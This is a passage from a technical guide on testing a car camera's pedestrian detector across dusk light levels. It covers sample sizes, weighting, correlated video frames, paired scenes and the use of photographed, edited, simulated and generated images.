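To show whether performance declines smoothly or has a dip or a step, a test set has to cover the whole evening, with enough pictures at each light level to give a reliable score. This section uses the example of a pedestrian detector for a car's front camera, which has to work from full daylight down to 0.1 lux.

### Choosing the light levels

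Illuminance on the road is a reasonable variable for this test because the BSI taxonomy and the US braking standard both use it. The reading should exclude light from the test car's headlamps, or it would jump whenever they came on. The tester should also note the sun's position, the cloud cover and any street lamps, since two pictures taken at the same illuminance can look very different.

The light levels should be spaced logarithmically, so that each step divides the light by about the same factor. A camera compensates for fading light by multiplying its exposure or gain, so a fall from 200 to 100 lux is more like a fall from 20 to 10 than a fall from 110 to 10. If the tester divided the range from 1 to 2,000 lux into ten equal steps, the lowest step, from 1 to about 200 lux, would contain more than seven of the range's eleven halvings, including most of civil twilight.

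With BSI's limits of 2,000 lux and 1 lux as the condition boundaries, twelve levels might cover the range like this:

| Illuminance | Position |
|---|---|
| 20,000 lux | Inside the day partition |
| 2,500 lux | Day side of the upper boundary |
| 1,600 lux | Transition side of the upper boundary |
| 500, 160, 50, 16 and 5 lux | Inside the transition band |
| 1.25 lux | Transition side of the lower boundary |
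| 0.8 lux | Night side of the lower boundary |
| 0.3 lux | Inside the night partition |
| 0.1 lux | Edge of the operational design domain |

The levels beside each boundary differ from it by a factor of 1.25. Moving them much closer would be impractical outdoors because the light changes quickly. On the equinox evening described earlier, it fell from about 400 lux at sunset to 30 lux twenty minutes later, halving roughly every five minutes. At that rate, a tester who accepts readings within 10% of the target has about a minute and a half to take the picture.

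The five levels inside the transition band matter more than those beside its edges, because a dip could lie anywhere in the band.

Each threshold in ordinary code should have its own pair of test levels, including any that switches the car's headlamps, if there is one. For *Vehicle Automatic Lower Beam Activation System Test Procedure Development* (2025), Voyzey, Mazzae and colleagues dimmed a lamp in small steps above the light sensors of five cars. The headlamps came on at levels from 529 to 4,240 lux, depending on the car. When the researchers raised the light again, the headlamps went off only at higher levels, from 2,051 lux to more than 7,000. The UN regulation that the team used as a guide requires headlamps to be on at 1,000 lux or less and off at 7,000 or more, and lets the manufacturer decide what they do in between.

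One of the cars, a Chevrolet Equinox, switched its headlamps on at 1,140 lux and off at 2,176. At 1,600 lux they would therefore be off in the evening and on in the morning. A tester who works only in the evening would miss the second case, so light levels near this threshold need pictures from both dusk and dawn. Voyzey and colleagues measured the light at the windscreen, facing the same way as the car's sensor, so their figures may not match readings taken on the road. Recording whether the headlamps are on for each picture is safer than inferring it from the light level.

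### From one value to a group of images

Each level in the table stands for a group of images, because one photograph can't show how well the detector generally performs at 1,600 lux. The result for each level is a recall with a margin of error. The groups should contain the same mix of streets, clothing and distances. Otherwise those factors, rather than the light, could explain a difference in recall between two levels.

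Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) show in *Making the Discrete Continuous* that unmatched groups can be misleading. They measured light by the average number of electrons it released in each pixel of the camera sensor inside a person's bounding box, which also depends on the person's clothing and the exposure time, not just the street lighting. When they sorted real photographs into ten brightness intervals, the detector's average precision was 0.32 in the darkest and 0.28 in the brightest, so darkness did not appear to reduce precision.

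They then took pictures of 500 brightly lit people and darkened the pictures in software to nearly 30 logarithmically spaced levels. When they raised the gain to compensate, as a camera would, average precision fell from 0.30 at 235 electrons to 0.19 at 2 electrons. Without that adjustment, it fell to zero at 3 electrons.

The darkest interval of real photographs ran from 3 to 34 electrons. Over almost the same range, the darkened people scored between 0.20 and 0.27 even with the gain adjusted, compared with 0.32 for people in the real photographs, possibly because the latter were easier to detect for other reasons, such as their size in the picture. In this study, average precision rose from 0.11 for the smallest people to 0.36 for the next size group.

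### Why a random test set hides dusk

Suppose the tester instead picks 1,800 pictures at random from normal driving, each with one pedestrian in it. Of these, 65% show day, 5% dusk and 30% night, and the detector's recall is 0.95 by day, 0.70 at dusk and 0.85 at night. Its overall recall is

0.65 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.9075

If the developer raises dusk recall to 0.90, two thirds of the misses at dusk disappear, but overall recall rises by only one point, to 0.9175. The test set also contains only about 90 dusk pictures, or about 13 for each of the seven levels between 1 and 2,000 lux. Even with all 90 pooled, the margin of error for dusk recall is ±9.5 points.

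A better plan is to take 600 pictures from each of the three conditions. The plain average over this set is 0.83, which is too low as an estimate of performance in normal driving because a third of the pictures now show dusk. The tester can correct it by weighting each result:

*R* = Σ *w<sub>k</sub>* *r<sub>k</sub>*

Here *r<sub>k</sub>* is the recall measured in condition *k*, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the share of pedestrians whom the detector meets in that condition in use. With weights of 0.65, 0.05 and 0.30, the estimate is again 0.9075. Its 95% margin of error, with *n<sub>k</sub>* pictures in each condition, is

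1.96 × √( Σ *w<sub>k</sub>*² *r<sub>k</sub>* (1 − *r<sub>k</sub>*) / *n<sub>k</sub>* )

The overall margin is 1.4 points, only slightly wider than the 1.3 for the random set of the same size. The margin for dusk alone shrinks from 9.5 points to 3.7.

Dussa-Zieger and colleagues require the test set to be a representative sample of operating conditions. A set with extra dusk pictures meets this requirement only if it is reweighted correctly. The weights might come from a fleet's records of light levels. For a driver who commutes in winter, they may be 50% day, 20% dusk and 30% night, which gives an overall recall of 0.87 from the same measurements.

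Weighting by condition corrects only the shares of day, dusk and night. If most of the dusk pictures come from 1,600 and 1.25 lux, the two ends of the band, each light level needs its own weight. Precision needs more care than recall because the number of predicted boxes differs between conditions. The tester must weight the counts of correct boxes and of all predicted boxes separately, then divide the first total by the second.

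### How many images

The margin of error determines how many images a group needs. For a share *p* and a margin *E*, the number is

*n* = *z*² *p* (1 − *p*) / *E*²

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is 0.5, so a tester who doesn't know the recall in advance can use that value to be safe. For a margin of 4 points, the formula gives 600.25, which rounds up to the 601 test cases in Dussa-Zieger and colleagues' example. Halving the margin to 2 points would take four times as many.

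The example requires 98% accuracy, so at least 589 of the 601 cases must pass. A model whose true accuracy is exactly 98% will fail this test by chance about four times in ten. To pass reliably, a model needs a true accuracy well above 98%.

They also describe sequential testing, in which the tester analyses results as they come in and can stop early. They estimate that this takes about 170 cases if accuracy stays at 98% or more. The tester has to fix the stopping rule beforehand, because someone who checks after every picture and stops at a favourable moment will overestimate the model's accuracy.

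For safety-critical systems, Dussa-Zieger and colleagues give a stricter example: 99% reliability with 95% confidence. If a detector's reliability is *R*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is *R<sup>n</sup>*. The tester needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 5% for a detector with a reliability of only 99%:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln *R* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

where *C* is the confidence level. The answer is 299 tests without a single failure. If the tester wants to allow one failure, the number rises to 473. The rule must again be chosen in advance, since running another 174 tests after a failure at test 290 would be a different and more lenient procedure.

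Passing 299 tests in a row is difficult. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 would still fail at least one of the 299 about a quarter of the time, and one with a recall of 0.70 would normally fail within the first few pictures. This criterion is therefore better suited to easier cases, such as an unobstructed pedestrian close to the car, than to detecting every distant figure in a street scene.

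Applying the 601-image rule to all twelve light levels would take 7,212 images. With so many groups, one may look bad by chance. Even if recall were identical at every level, there would be a 46% chance that at least one of twelve independent 95% intervals missed the true value. A low score at 16 lux is therefore a reason to collect new pictures at that level, and the second set gives better evidence of a dip than the first.

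### Frames from one scene

These formulas assume that tests are independent, but successive video frames are not. If a detector misses a woman in a dark coat in one frame, it will probably miss her in the next.

The same problem occurs in tests of language models when questions come in related groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error that accounts for it. The calculation compares every pair of results from the same group and increases the standard error if they tend to lie on the same side of the average. Each group counts as one observation if its results are always identical, and the usual formula applies if they are unrelated.

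For planning, the design effect is easier to use. It is the factor by which the tester has to multiply the number of images, and *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives it as

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the average number of images in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. Suppose the tester has 600 frames, 60 from each of ten scenes, and the correlation is 0.5. The design effect is 30.5, so the 600 frames are worth about 20 independent pictures. The margin of error is then 22 points instead of 4.

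Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. In that study's comparisons of language models, with about 859 questions per subject, the highest correlation was 0.036, which produced a design effect of 31.5. Frames from one street are probably much more alike than questions from one school subject.

The remedy is to collect more scenes. Six hundred scenes with one frame each are far more informative than ten scenes with 60 frames each. In the Waymo dataset, if each of the roughly 105 dawn and dusk scenes counted as one observation, the margin of error would be almost 10 percentage points, no matter how many frames a tester used. The scenes should also come from different evenings, because scenes photographed on the same evening share the same sky.

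### The same scene in each light

Repeating a scene is useful when little besides the light changes between pictures. If a fixed camera photographs the same street and mannequin at all twelve light levels, the tester can compare the detector's results scene by scene, so scenes that are hard in any light add less noise to the comparison.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets out the calculation for two language models that answer the same questions. It carries over directly, with scenes in place of questions and two light levels in place of two models. For each scene, the tester records a difference *d*: 1 if the detector finds the pedestrian by day but misses her at dusk, −1 if the reverse happens, and 0 if the two results agree. The average of *d* is the drop in recall, and its standard error is

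√( Var(*d*) / *n* )

Suppose a tester photographs the same 600 scenes by day and at dusk, with one pedestrian in each. The detector finds 570 pedestrians by day and 540 at dusk: it misses 40 at dusk that it found by day, and finds 10 that it missed by day. Recall falls by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. If the tester had used 600 different scenes at dusk, the margin would have been 3.0 points, and it would have taken about 1,020 scenes in each light to match the precision of the paired test. The advantage of pairing depends on how well the day and dusk results agree, and there would be none if the detector's misses by day and at dusk were unrelated.

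The match between pictures has to be close. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) compared day and night recordings from roadside lidar sensors as cars and SUVs drove past at 10 km/h. The researchers paired recordings where the vehicle's position differed by no more than 15 cm, which gave 106 to 493 pairs in each of eight comparisons. The median ratio of daytime to night-time laser points on the vehicle was between 0.98 and 1.04. Lidar supplies its own light, so it should return similar counts by day and night, and the result suggests the matching worked. Someone testing a vision model could use lidar in the same way to check that the scene itself hasn't changed between pictures.

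Pairing doesn't make up for a lack of variety. Photographing ten streets at twelve light levels can show precisely how the detector behaves in those streets, but it gives little evidence about other streets.

### Spreading tests along a boundary

None of these formulas determines how many tests in a limited set should lie near a boundary. Hiroshima University's *How many test cases are enough?* presents a study by its researchers as a way to choose the tests most likely to find a defect. That study, *Optimal test case generation for boundary value analysis* (Guo, Okamura and Dohi, 2024), fixed the number at 30 to 50 tests per program and worked out where to put them, so how many tests are enough remains an open question.

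One of their programs decides from two scores whether a student has passed an English exam. Since each score can range from 0 to 100, the boundary between passing and failing is a line through a grid of score pairs. Together with the limits for valid scores, the program has 963 boundary values, far more than a tester would want to run. Guo and colleagues therefore measure how far a set of tests is from covering them all. For each boundary value, they count the steps of one point to the nearest test in the same partition, and take the largest count:

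max<sub>*y*</sub> min<sub>*x*</sub> *d*(*x*, *y*)

where *y* runs over the boundary values and *x* over the tests. They call the largest result over all partitions the boundary coverage distance. A small distance means that no stretch of the boundary is far from a test. Their program begins with random tests, tries 10,000 replacements, and keeps those that reduce the distance.

The researchers inserted artificial faults into five programs to compare the methods. Random tests caught 36% to 66% of the faults, depending on the program. The researchers tried ten versions of their own method, and the best, which used average distances instead of the largest, caught 80% to 100%. Some of the other versions did no better than random tests on certain programs. Many of the faults were off-by-one errors, which favour tests at boundaries. The researchers had to find the boundary points by hand, between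 279 and 1,092 for each program.

A tester can use the measure without knowing the detector's decision boundary. With the twelve levels, all light in the transition band is within a factor of two of a tested level. But the boundary at 2,000 lux, like the one in the exam program, contains many points. It includes every scene in that light, with wet or dry roads and child or adult pedestrians, so a hundred pictures of one dry street would cover very little of it.

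### Dusk in the rain

The next step is to decide which other conditions to combine with each light level. Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch addressed this problem in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020). Their example is a child crossing the road at a junction in front of a car. They described the scene in ten categories, including time of day (morning, day, evening or night), rain, fog, the state of the road and the pedestrian's contrast with the background. They also ruled out impossible combinations, making the simplifying assumption that a wet or icy road always has reflections.

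This left 9,216 possible scenes. The team settled for covering every pair of conditions, such as evening with rain. A standard program covered all 321 pairs with 21 scenes. Covering every combination of three conditions took 73 scenes.

Random selection did worse. A random set of 21 scenes missed about 28.5 pairs on average, and a set of 50 missed about 3.2. Even sets of 100 sometimes missed one or two. Eight scenes that the team had already made covered 175 pairs, or 54.5%, and the program added 15 more to cover the rest.

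They also examined Cityscapes, a public collection of labelled street images. The 2,307 training images they analysed covered 89.8% of the pairs, and the 464 validation images covered 82.9%. These figures don't measure coverage of lighting conditions, because the categories recorded only whether each of 34 labels, such as "tunnel" or "bus", appeared in an image. Some of the gaps were harmless, since a few labels had the same value in every image. The lack of tunnels in the validation images was more serious, because a tester couldn't use those images to check the detector in tunnels.

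In a later experiment, the team added a category for grip, with four levels, to 420 existing descriptions of roads. They needed 63 more descriptions to cover the new pairs if all the old ones had normal grip, but usually none if grip already varied at random. Similarly, a tester who adds light level to an existing plan may find that pictures taken at many different light levels already cover most of the new pairs, provided that someone recorded the light readings.

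Gladisch and colleagues say they are interested in individual tests rather than a statistical total. One picture per pair gives little information about how often a detector fails, so the 21 scenes are more useful as a plan for filling the groups. The tester can make sure each light level includes rain, fog and low contrast, then collect many pictures of the combinations that matter most. BDD100K's 55 validation images of rain at dawn or dusk would give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, even if all were independent.

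The US braking standard doesn't fill this gap, because its official tests, as set out in the eCFR, exclude rain and fog as well as dusk. A car can therefore pass them without being tested on a wet evening.

### What counts as a failure

The pass criteria for a whole car are simple. Under the same standard, it must brake in time to avoid hitting the pedestrian mannequin. It must also avoid braking needlessly. When it drives over a steel plate in the road, automatic braking may not add 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking. A detector needs more detailed criteria, because it can miss a pedestrian in several frames and still detect her in time for the car to stop.

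When counting missed pedestrians, the tester should set a maximum distance or a minimum size in the picture. For a car at 50 km/h, missing a person 15 metres ahead is more dangerous than missing one 150 metres ahead, and if both count equally, many distant misses could hide a few dangerous ones. The same limit has to apply at every light level. If the tester excluded people who appear small only from the dark pictures, the detector would seem to improve at night.

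Recall also ignores the order of the misses. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian in 24 of the 30 frames in one second of video. If the six misses are scattered, software that tracks objects from frame to frame can probably fill the gaps. If they are consecutive, a car moving at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres without detecting her. The tester should record the longest run of misses and how often the detector switches between finding and missing the pedestrian.

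Testers can measure flicker without labels by using a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. Here the rule is that a slight loss of light shouldn't make the detector lose a stationary pedestrian. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues warn that such rules don't catch every error. A detector that never finds the pedestrian satisfies this rule, so testers still have to measure recall.

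Overconfidence is a failure if other software relies on the detector's confidence scores. At each light level, the tester can compare the boxes' scores with the share of boxes that are correct, as Sun and colleagues did for pixels. A gap that is the same at every level might be easy to correct, but one that appears only at dusk is harder to deal with because the planning software would have to give the same score less weight as the light fades. This check leaves out pedestrians for whom the detector drew no box.

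Some dark pictures have no agreed answer. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues suggest having several people label the same data independently, especially where the right label is doubtful. Simple agreement can look better than it is. Suppose two people each see a pedestrian in 180 of 200 pictures and agree on 180 of the 200. That is 90% agreement, but two people who said yes 90% of the time at random would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, one of the measures in the syllabus, corrects for this:

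*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. In this case *κ* is 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Poor labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. Pais and colleagues compared real dark pictures with artificially darkened ones, which kept the labels from their bright originals. At a required overlap of at least 0.8 between predicted and labelled boxes, average precision was 0.15 on the real pictures and 0.18 on the darkened ones. They suggest that people may have drawn less accurate boxes on the real dark pictures, but the detector may also have responded to other differences between the two sets.

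Paired scenes let the tester keep disputed pictures, which include many of the hardest cases. The daylight picture shows where the mannequin stands, so the tester can use the same box at every light level. The label is still correct even if nobody can see the mannequin at 0.1 lux. The specification requires detection at that level, so a miss counts as a failure of the system, even if the camera or headlamps are at fault and retraining the detector could not fix it. For ordinary street pictures without a daylight partner, the tester can report recall with and without the disputed images. A large difference would show that the result depends heavily on the disputed labels.

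## Photographing, editing, simulating and generating the images

A tester can obtain the same scene at a dozen light levels in four ways: photograph it through nightfall, darken or restyle a daytime picture, lower the sun in a simulator, or have a generative model change the light. Photographs capture all the effects of nightfall, but also changes in the scene that the tester didn't want. The artificial methods keep the scene fixed but leave out some of the effects.

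### One street through nightfall

The simplest arrangement is a fixed camera. The tester mounts it before sunset, stands a mannequin in view, and records a picture and a light reading every minute until dark. If the light halves every five minutes, as it did on the equinox evening, each picture has about 13% less light than the one before. The viewpoint, buildings and mannequin stay the same, while the street lamps come on and the camera adjusts its exposure as it would in use. Traffic still changes from minute to minute. The main weakness, as with any paired scenes, is that it covers few streets.

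A car that repeats a route photographs more streets, but its pictures of each place match less exactly. *1 Year, 1000km*, by Maddern, Pascoe and colleagues, describes the Oxford RobotCar dataset. The team drove a route of about 10 km through central Oxford more than 100 times between May 2014 and December 2015. The car's six cameras took almost 20 million pictures, some at dawn, dusk and night. Roadworks forced detours, and one junction with traffic lights became a roundabout. The team's own exposure program for one camera reacted slowly and sometimes overexposed the pictures, which another car's camera might not do.

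The drives that researchers compare can be months apart. *Probabilistic Appearance-Invariant Topometric Localization with New Place Awareness* (2021), a study of how a vehicle can work out its position from images, used a daytime drive from March 2015, a dusk drive from November 2014 and a night drive from December 2014, all from the same dataset. The dusk drive began at 16:07, within a few minutes of sunset. The condition labels on the dataset's website, Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford RobotCar Dataset* (2016), include dusk and night but not dawn. However, *DisPlacing Objects* (2023), a study of vehicle detection, used a dawn drive for training and dusk images for validation.

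*Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2020) describes the Dark Zurich dataset, which avoided the gap of months because each lap was driven several times on the same day, from daylight through twilight into night. The training laps gave 3,041 daytime, 2,920 twilight and 2,416 night pictures. A program used GPS to pair each dark picture with the daytime picture taken nearest to it.

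The pairs match only roughly. The researchers tried to align them by finding points that appear in both pictures, but for 1,852 of the 2,920 twilight pictures (63%) their program found fewer than 14 reliable points. The car may have been in a slightly different place, or the light may have made the same wall look different. Other cars and pedestrians had also moved. The 201 pictures with detailed labels all show night, so anyone using this set to test a pedestrian detector at dusk would have to label the twilight pictures and work out a light level for each.

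### The daylight answer as the expected result

Pairs like these can be used to test a metamorphic relation: if the detector finds a pedestrian by day, it should still find her in the same scene with less light. The tester doesn't need a label for the dark picture, because the daylight result serves as the expected one. The reverse doesn't always hold, so an extra box in the darker picture is not necessarily a mistake. Headlamps may reveal someone whom a hard noon shadow had hidden.

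At some point, though, the picture is too dark for anyone to see the pedestrian. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) measured that limit for photographs of cars. About 2,000 people saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and said whether they contained a car. Some pictures were originals and others had an effect such as changed brightness, changed contrast or frost. The researchers scored each effect from 0, for no visible loss, to 1, for the loss of all visible information. People's accuracy fell significantly only beyond 0.87 for brightness and 0.77 for contrast. The researchers require that a network's accuracy not fall before those limits either.

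Another proposed version needs no labels. It requires the network's answers on the altered pictures to agree with its answers on the originals. This version has its own limits on how much the pictures can be altered, because people may start changing their answers before they become less accurate overall. The limit for changes in image contrast was only 0.28.

The limits apply only to pictures like those tested. With a second collection of much lower resolution, the limits for accuracy fell to 0.78 for brightness and 0.63 for contrast. A distant pedestrian would probably vanish sooner than a car that fills the frame, so a tester would have to repeat the experiment with street scenes. A follow-up, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), tested 14 effects over the whole range, up to the loss of all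 visible information, and found a larger gap between networks and people than earlier tests had shown.

For the real night pictures in Dark Zurich, annotators first marked the parts they could identify with certainty, then labelled as much of the rest as they could with the help of the corresponding daytime pictures. Of the 366.8 million labelled pixels, they had been unable to identify 90.2 million (25%) from the night pictures alone.

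Sakaridis and colleagues built this uncertainty into the score. In the unrecognisable parts, a model may give either the correct label or "invalid", their label for "can't tell". For each class, such as pedestrian, the score is

(*TP* + *TI*) / (*TP* + *TI* + *FP* + *FN* + *FI*)

where *TP* counts pixels with the correct label, *TI* the unrecognisable pixels that the model marked invalid, and *FI* the recognisable ones that it marked invalid. *FP* counts pixels that it wrongly gave to the class, and *FN* those that it wrongly gave to another class. Suppose a pedestrian covers 100 pixels, 60 of them recognisable. A model labels 50 of those correctly and marks the other 10 invalid. It marks 30 of the dark pixels invalid and calls the last 10 "road". Its score is 80/100, or 0.80, whereas a score that gave no credit for *TI* would be 0.50.

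A specification may still require the whole system to find pedestrians beyond the human limit. A network's limits may also differ from people's, since brightening the night pictures in *DarkDriving* with software more than tripled a detector's score.

### Darkening and restyling photographs

The easiest way to get a darker picture is to multiply every pixel value in a daytime photograph by a number below 1. A pedestrian in the photograph keeps the same position, coat and bounding box, so the metamorphic relation applies exactly. But the short, hard noon shadows also stay, the headlamps remain off, and the sky darkens as much as the road, although at dusk the sky is usually the brightest part of the scene.

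Darkening a bright picture by editing also gets the noise wrong. Light arrives in random amounts, and if it releases *N* electrons in a pixel on average, the typical variation is √*N*. At 235 electrons, the brightest level in Pais and colleagues' dimming experiment, the variation is about 15 electrons, or 6.5% of the signal. At 2 electrons, the darkest level, it is about 71% of the signal. Dividing the bright picture's values by 117 makes it as dark as the darkest one but leaves the noise at 6.5%. A realistic edit has to add the missing noise, then brighten the picture again as the camera would and blur anything that moves during the longer exposure.

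These changes may do more harm together than separately. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) treats image changes as metamorphic relations with several levels of severity and tests them in combination. If a model is right on 90% of pictures after one change and 80% after another, it should be right on 72% after both, provided the changes act independently. A lower figure means that each change worsens the effect of the other. The program tests one or two changes at a time and uses the results to predict what happens with three or four. In five classification tasks, its overall estimates were off by less than 7%.

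Three image changes, such as darkening, blur and noise, give 216 combinations if each has six levels, counting "none" as a level. Testing nightfall takes far fewer, because the camera's settings tie blur and noise to the light level. A tester who knows how the camera responds can test only the sequence of combinations that occurs as the light fades, and skip those such as heavy noise in bright sunshine.

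Style transfer can change more than the brightness. Sakaridis and colleagues used CycleGAN to give labelled daytime pictures the look of twilight while keeping their labels. CycleGAN learns from a collection of daytime pictures and a collection of twilight pictures, which needn't show the same places. One network turns day into twilight and another turns the result back, and training penalises any difference between the restored picture and the original. Other networks learn to tell converted pictures from real ones, which pushes the conversions towards realism.

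A trained image converter can alter colours, skies and lamps together, but Sakaridis and colleagues note that the converted pictures contain unrealistic artefacts. A converter trained on all of twilight doesn't let the tester choose how dark the picture should be. To produce a series of light levels, the tester could sort the real twilight pictures by solar elevation and train a separate converter for each group, if the groups were large enough.

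### Raising the severity until the detector fails

Editing photographs lets testers strengthen an effect in small steps and record where a detector first fails. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Pettersen and Zhu, 2026) did this with 100 photographs, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO, a general image collection. Software added fog, rain, snow, shadow or sun flare, or made each picture brighter or darker, at strengths from 0 to 100% in steps of 2.5%.

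The expected result was the detector's own answer on the unaltered picture. A failure meant that the label changed or the new box no longer overlapped the old one enough. The lowest strength at which this happened was the picture's first failure point, and the average over all the pictures was the detector's score. For two versions of YOLO, the scores were:

| Effect | YOLOv5s | YOLOv11s |
|---|---|---|
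| Fog | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| Rain | 39.4% | 40.3% |
| Snow | 19.3% | 15.1% |
| Shadow | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| Sun flare | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| Brighter | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| Darker | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| Average | 43.0% | 43.5% |

Two other detectors, Faster R-CNN and Detectron2, averaged 71.9% and 39.6%. Faster R-CNN scored 98.8% for darkening and never failed when the pictures became brighter.

Pettersen and Zhu are too optimistic in concluding from the darkening scores that the detectors can operate effectively at night. In the real evening at the racetrack, a cone detector had almost stopped working by dusk. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that their dark pictures lack headlamps and that the strengths still need to be calibrated against real conditions. If strength meant the share of light removed from a road at 20,000 lux, a strength of 97.5% would leave 500 lux, which is still brighter than a clear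 sunset. The next step would be total darkness, so all of dusk would lie between the last two steps. A sweep through dusk therefore needs logarithmic steps, like the twelve test levels.

An average is also a poor safety limit. Faster R-CNN's score for fog was 70%, and Pettersen and Zhu suggest that relying on the model in fog above that strength could be dangerous. But a model would also average 70% if it first failed at 40% on one picture, 70% on another and 100% on a third. The spread was large in practice, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points for Detectron2 in fog. A more cautious limit would be the strength at which the model has failed on 5% of pictures.

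Each test tracked only the object that the detector recognised best. In a street scene, that might be a large car nearby, which the detector could still recognise long after it had lost a pedestrian at the kerb. A sweep for pedestrians would have to track each one separately.

Pettersen and Zhu blame the editing software for some sudden changes in confidence because they affected every detector at once. In rain, all the detectors lost confidence abruptly at strengths of about 40% and 60%. In snow, confidence dropped between strengths of 0 and 2.5% and then partly recovered. A tester who finds a sudden change at dusk can check whether several unrelated detectors show it too.

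They also applied the method to versions of a racing team's cone detector. Extra training, mostly on pictures with synthetic weather and lighting, raised the average score from 83.9% to 89.6%, but further training did not raise it more. In sun flare the score rose from 65% to 92.5%, while in snow the versions with extra training did worse than the original. Since the tests also used synthetic effects, the gains may partly reflect familiarity with them and may not carry over to real weather.

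### Lowering the sun in a simulator

A simulator builds the scene from three-dimensional models and calculates what a camera would see. If it has a setting for the sun's elevation, the tester can run the same scene with the sun at 5°, 0°, −3° and −6° while the same pedestrian takes the same steps. The shadows lengthen correctly, and the program has her exact position even in complete darkness.

Ready-made recordings don't always match well. *LoST?* (2018), a study of place recognition, used dawn and autumn drives through a virtual city from the SYNTHIA dataset. Both are about 1.5 km long, but one has 941 frames and the other 742, so a tester could not simply compare them frame by frame.

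A simulation's realism depends on what the simulator's makers included. Lowering the sun doesn't switch on the headlamps unless there is a rule for it, and the simulated camera may have no noise or exposure limit. If the rule turns on every lamp at the same solar elevation, the detector's results may change abruptly at that point, although drivers on a real road switch on their lamps at different times. To cover dusk, the tester would need to check the simulated light levels against meter readings and match the simulated camera's response to the real one's.

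In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) used generative models to alter a simulator's images, to try to widen the range of conditions it could show. The simulator still moved the car along the original road, but the driving software received the altered images. They prepared 52 conditions, including dawn, sunset, dusk and evening, but used only nine in the main driving tests, and night was the only low-light condition among those nine.

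In 108 test runs, the repainted pictures revealed 600 failures in four lane-keeping systems, 20 times as many as the simulator's own conditions did. The repainting method that revealed the most failures also produced the pictures people rated least realistic. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the lack of realism may itself have caused failures, in which case some of the 600 might never happen on a real road.

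Another of their methods repainted everything except the road, which kept the lanes in place. Using it to turn a daytime image into a dusk one would leave a daylit road under an evening sky, so a tester would need a method that also relights the road.

### Changing the light with a generative model

Baresi and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture in small steps, guided by text. Some can also edit an existing photograph. In *Cityscape-Adverse*, Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) used one to edit 500 daytime street pictures from the Cityscapes collection, with instructions such as "change to night scene with lights on". They produced eight versions of each picture, including dawn and night but not dusk, and kept the original labels.

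People then checked whether the edits looked credible and left the layout intact. They accepted all 500 dawn and all 500 night pictures. Changes of weather and season caused more problems. For example, part of a person turned to mist in one foggy picture, and a flower garden replaced the road in a spring picture. The checkers prioritised layout and accepted minor colour distortions, so the 100% acceptance rate doesn't mean that every dawn picture looked real.

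Six models that label every pixel had an average overlap with the correct regions of 78.8 on the original pictures, 67.3 at dawn, 61.7 at night and only 55.6 on the "sunny" pictures. Sunshine is unlikely to be harder than night for models trained on daytime pictures, so part of the loss may come from the editing itself, though harsh shadows are another possible cause. A useful control would be to ask the generator for a different picture in the same light, because nightfall could not explain any loss there.

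In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) made the change gradual, rather than making single edits. For each kind of object, they trained a small add-on to a diffusion model that shifts its output from, say, a car towards a car in heavy snow, with a number setting the strength of the shift. The add-on stays off for the first quarter of the generation steps, when the overall layout takes shape, so the scene remains similar as the snow gets heavier.

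One study tested more than 40 image classifiers on 100 kinds of object, using eight changes of style and six of weather or dust, each at several strengths. The failure point is the lowest strength at which a classifier gets a picture wrong. With snow, failures increased gradually as the strength rose, but with a cartoon style most occurred at a strength of about 1.5, possibly because "comic book" is among the labels the classifiers can choose. With a painting style, failures rose sharply at 1.5 for one classifier and gradually for another. The ranking of classifiers also changed with strength, so testing at a single strength could lead to choosing the wrong classifier.

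A program removed pictures in which the original object was no longer recognisable. On hand-labelled examples, it caught 88% of these pictures, but it also discarded 12% of the good ones. A survey of people then found that about 1% of the remaining pictures still did not show the right object.

None of the 14 changes involves daylight. A tester could train an add-on to shift a street towards "a street at night", but nothing guarantees that a half-strength version would look like dusk. It might show an evenly dim street, without the lit lamps and bright sky of real dusk. The tester would have to compare the intermediate pictures with real twilight and assign each strength a light level. For a detector, the filter would also need to check that every pedestrian was still in the right place, which is stricter than checking that one main object is still recognisable.

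### Synthetic scores against real ones

Two studies compared how well models that label every pixel perform on synthetic and real pictures of bad conditions. Both report correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are high when the models that do well on one set also do well on the other.

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models on images altered with 15 simple effects such as noise, blur and fog. The models' average scores over all 15 had a correlation of 0.759 with their scores on real photographs of bad conditions. The correlation was 0.867 for snow alone, but only 0.349 for fog. Synthetic brightness had a correlation of 0.270 with real night, but the brightness effect in this standard set makes pictures lighter, so the result doesn't show that darkening is a poor substitute for night. The results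 do show that the average score over many effects can be a good predictor of real performance even when the score on one effect is a poor predictor for the condition the tester cares about.

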